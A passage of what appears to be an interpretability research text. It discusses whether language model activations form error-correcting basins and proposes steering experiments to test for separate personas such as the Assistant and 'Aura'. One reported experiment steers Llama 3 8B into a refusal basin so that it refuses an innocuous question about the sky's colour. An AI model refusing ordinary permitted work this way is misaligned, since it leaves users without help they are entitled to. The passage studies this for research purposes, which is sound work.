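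In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations around a circle that kept their length constant and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. The output changed slowly around a real activation, so the layers shrink small errors there relative to errors elsewhere. It changed much faster at a barrier between two real activations.

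The controls included artificial activations drawn from a single cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Many clustering studies lack this baseline. Pairs of artificial activations typically had no barrier between them, and barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where guessing would give 0.5.

Finlayson and colleagues also found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. They asked Llama 3 8B why the sky is blue and pushed its activation into the refusal basin for only the first token of the reply. The model refused, and the activations for later tokens stayed in the refusal basin without another push. The model may have switched state, but the refusal already begun in the text could also explain why it kept refusing.

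Researchers could use these methods to test for boundaries between personas by comparing activations for the same words spoken by two characters. Any barrier between the characters would have to be higher than the barriers between activations from the same character, because ordinary activations have barriers between them too. One limitation is that this kind of error correction happens across the layers as a model processes one token, whereas a persona has to last for many tokens.

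### Return, occupancy and switching points

Three measurements over the course of a conversation could distinguish a continuum from separate basins.

The first test is whether the model returns to its original position after being steered away from it. Researchers would steer the model during one reply, stop, and track its position over the next few replies. If it stays where they left it, there is no basin. If it returns after pushes of every size, there is probably one basin. If there are two, it should return after small pushes but settle in the other persona after large ones, with a fairly sharp threshold between small and large.

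The second is how often the model occupies each position. If there are two basins, the positions of single replies should form two peaks, as in the test with instructions that change in small steps from one role to another. But two kinds of user message can also produce two peaks, since a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends heavily on the latest message. Two peaks are much better evidence of basins when every message puts the model under the same intermediate pressure than when some messages are about coding and others are about therapy.

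The third is whether the model switches at different points in each direction. A user could become steadily more mystical over 20 turns, then more businesslike over the next 20. A model with one resting point might also appear to switch late in both directions if it responds slowly. To rule this out, researchers could stop halfway in each direction and keep the pressure constant. A slow model would end up in the same place either way, while the place where a model with two basins stayed would depend on the direction it came from.

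The text of the conversation complicates all three measurements, because each reply influences the next one. Researchers could use steering and caching to get round this. They could make two copies of a model write the same neutral reply, word for word, while steering one towards the Assistant and the other towards Aura. The two conversations would then have identical text but different stored activations. After the steering stops, both copies would receive the same messages, and the influence of the steered reply should fade as the conversation grows. If the two copies come to behave alike, the difference between them was only a temporary effect of the steering. If each settles into its own character, and does so after steering at many different strengths, that would be hard to explain without a boundary between the two characters.
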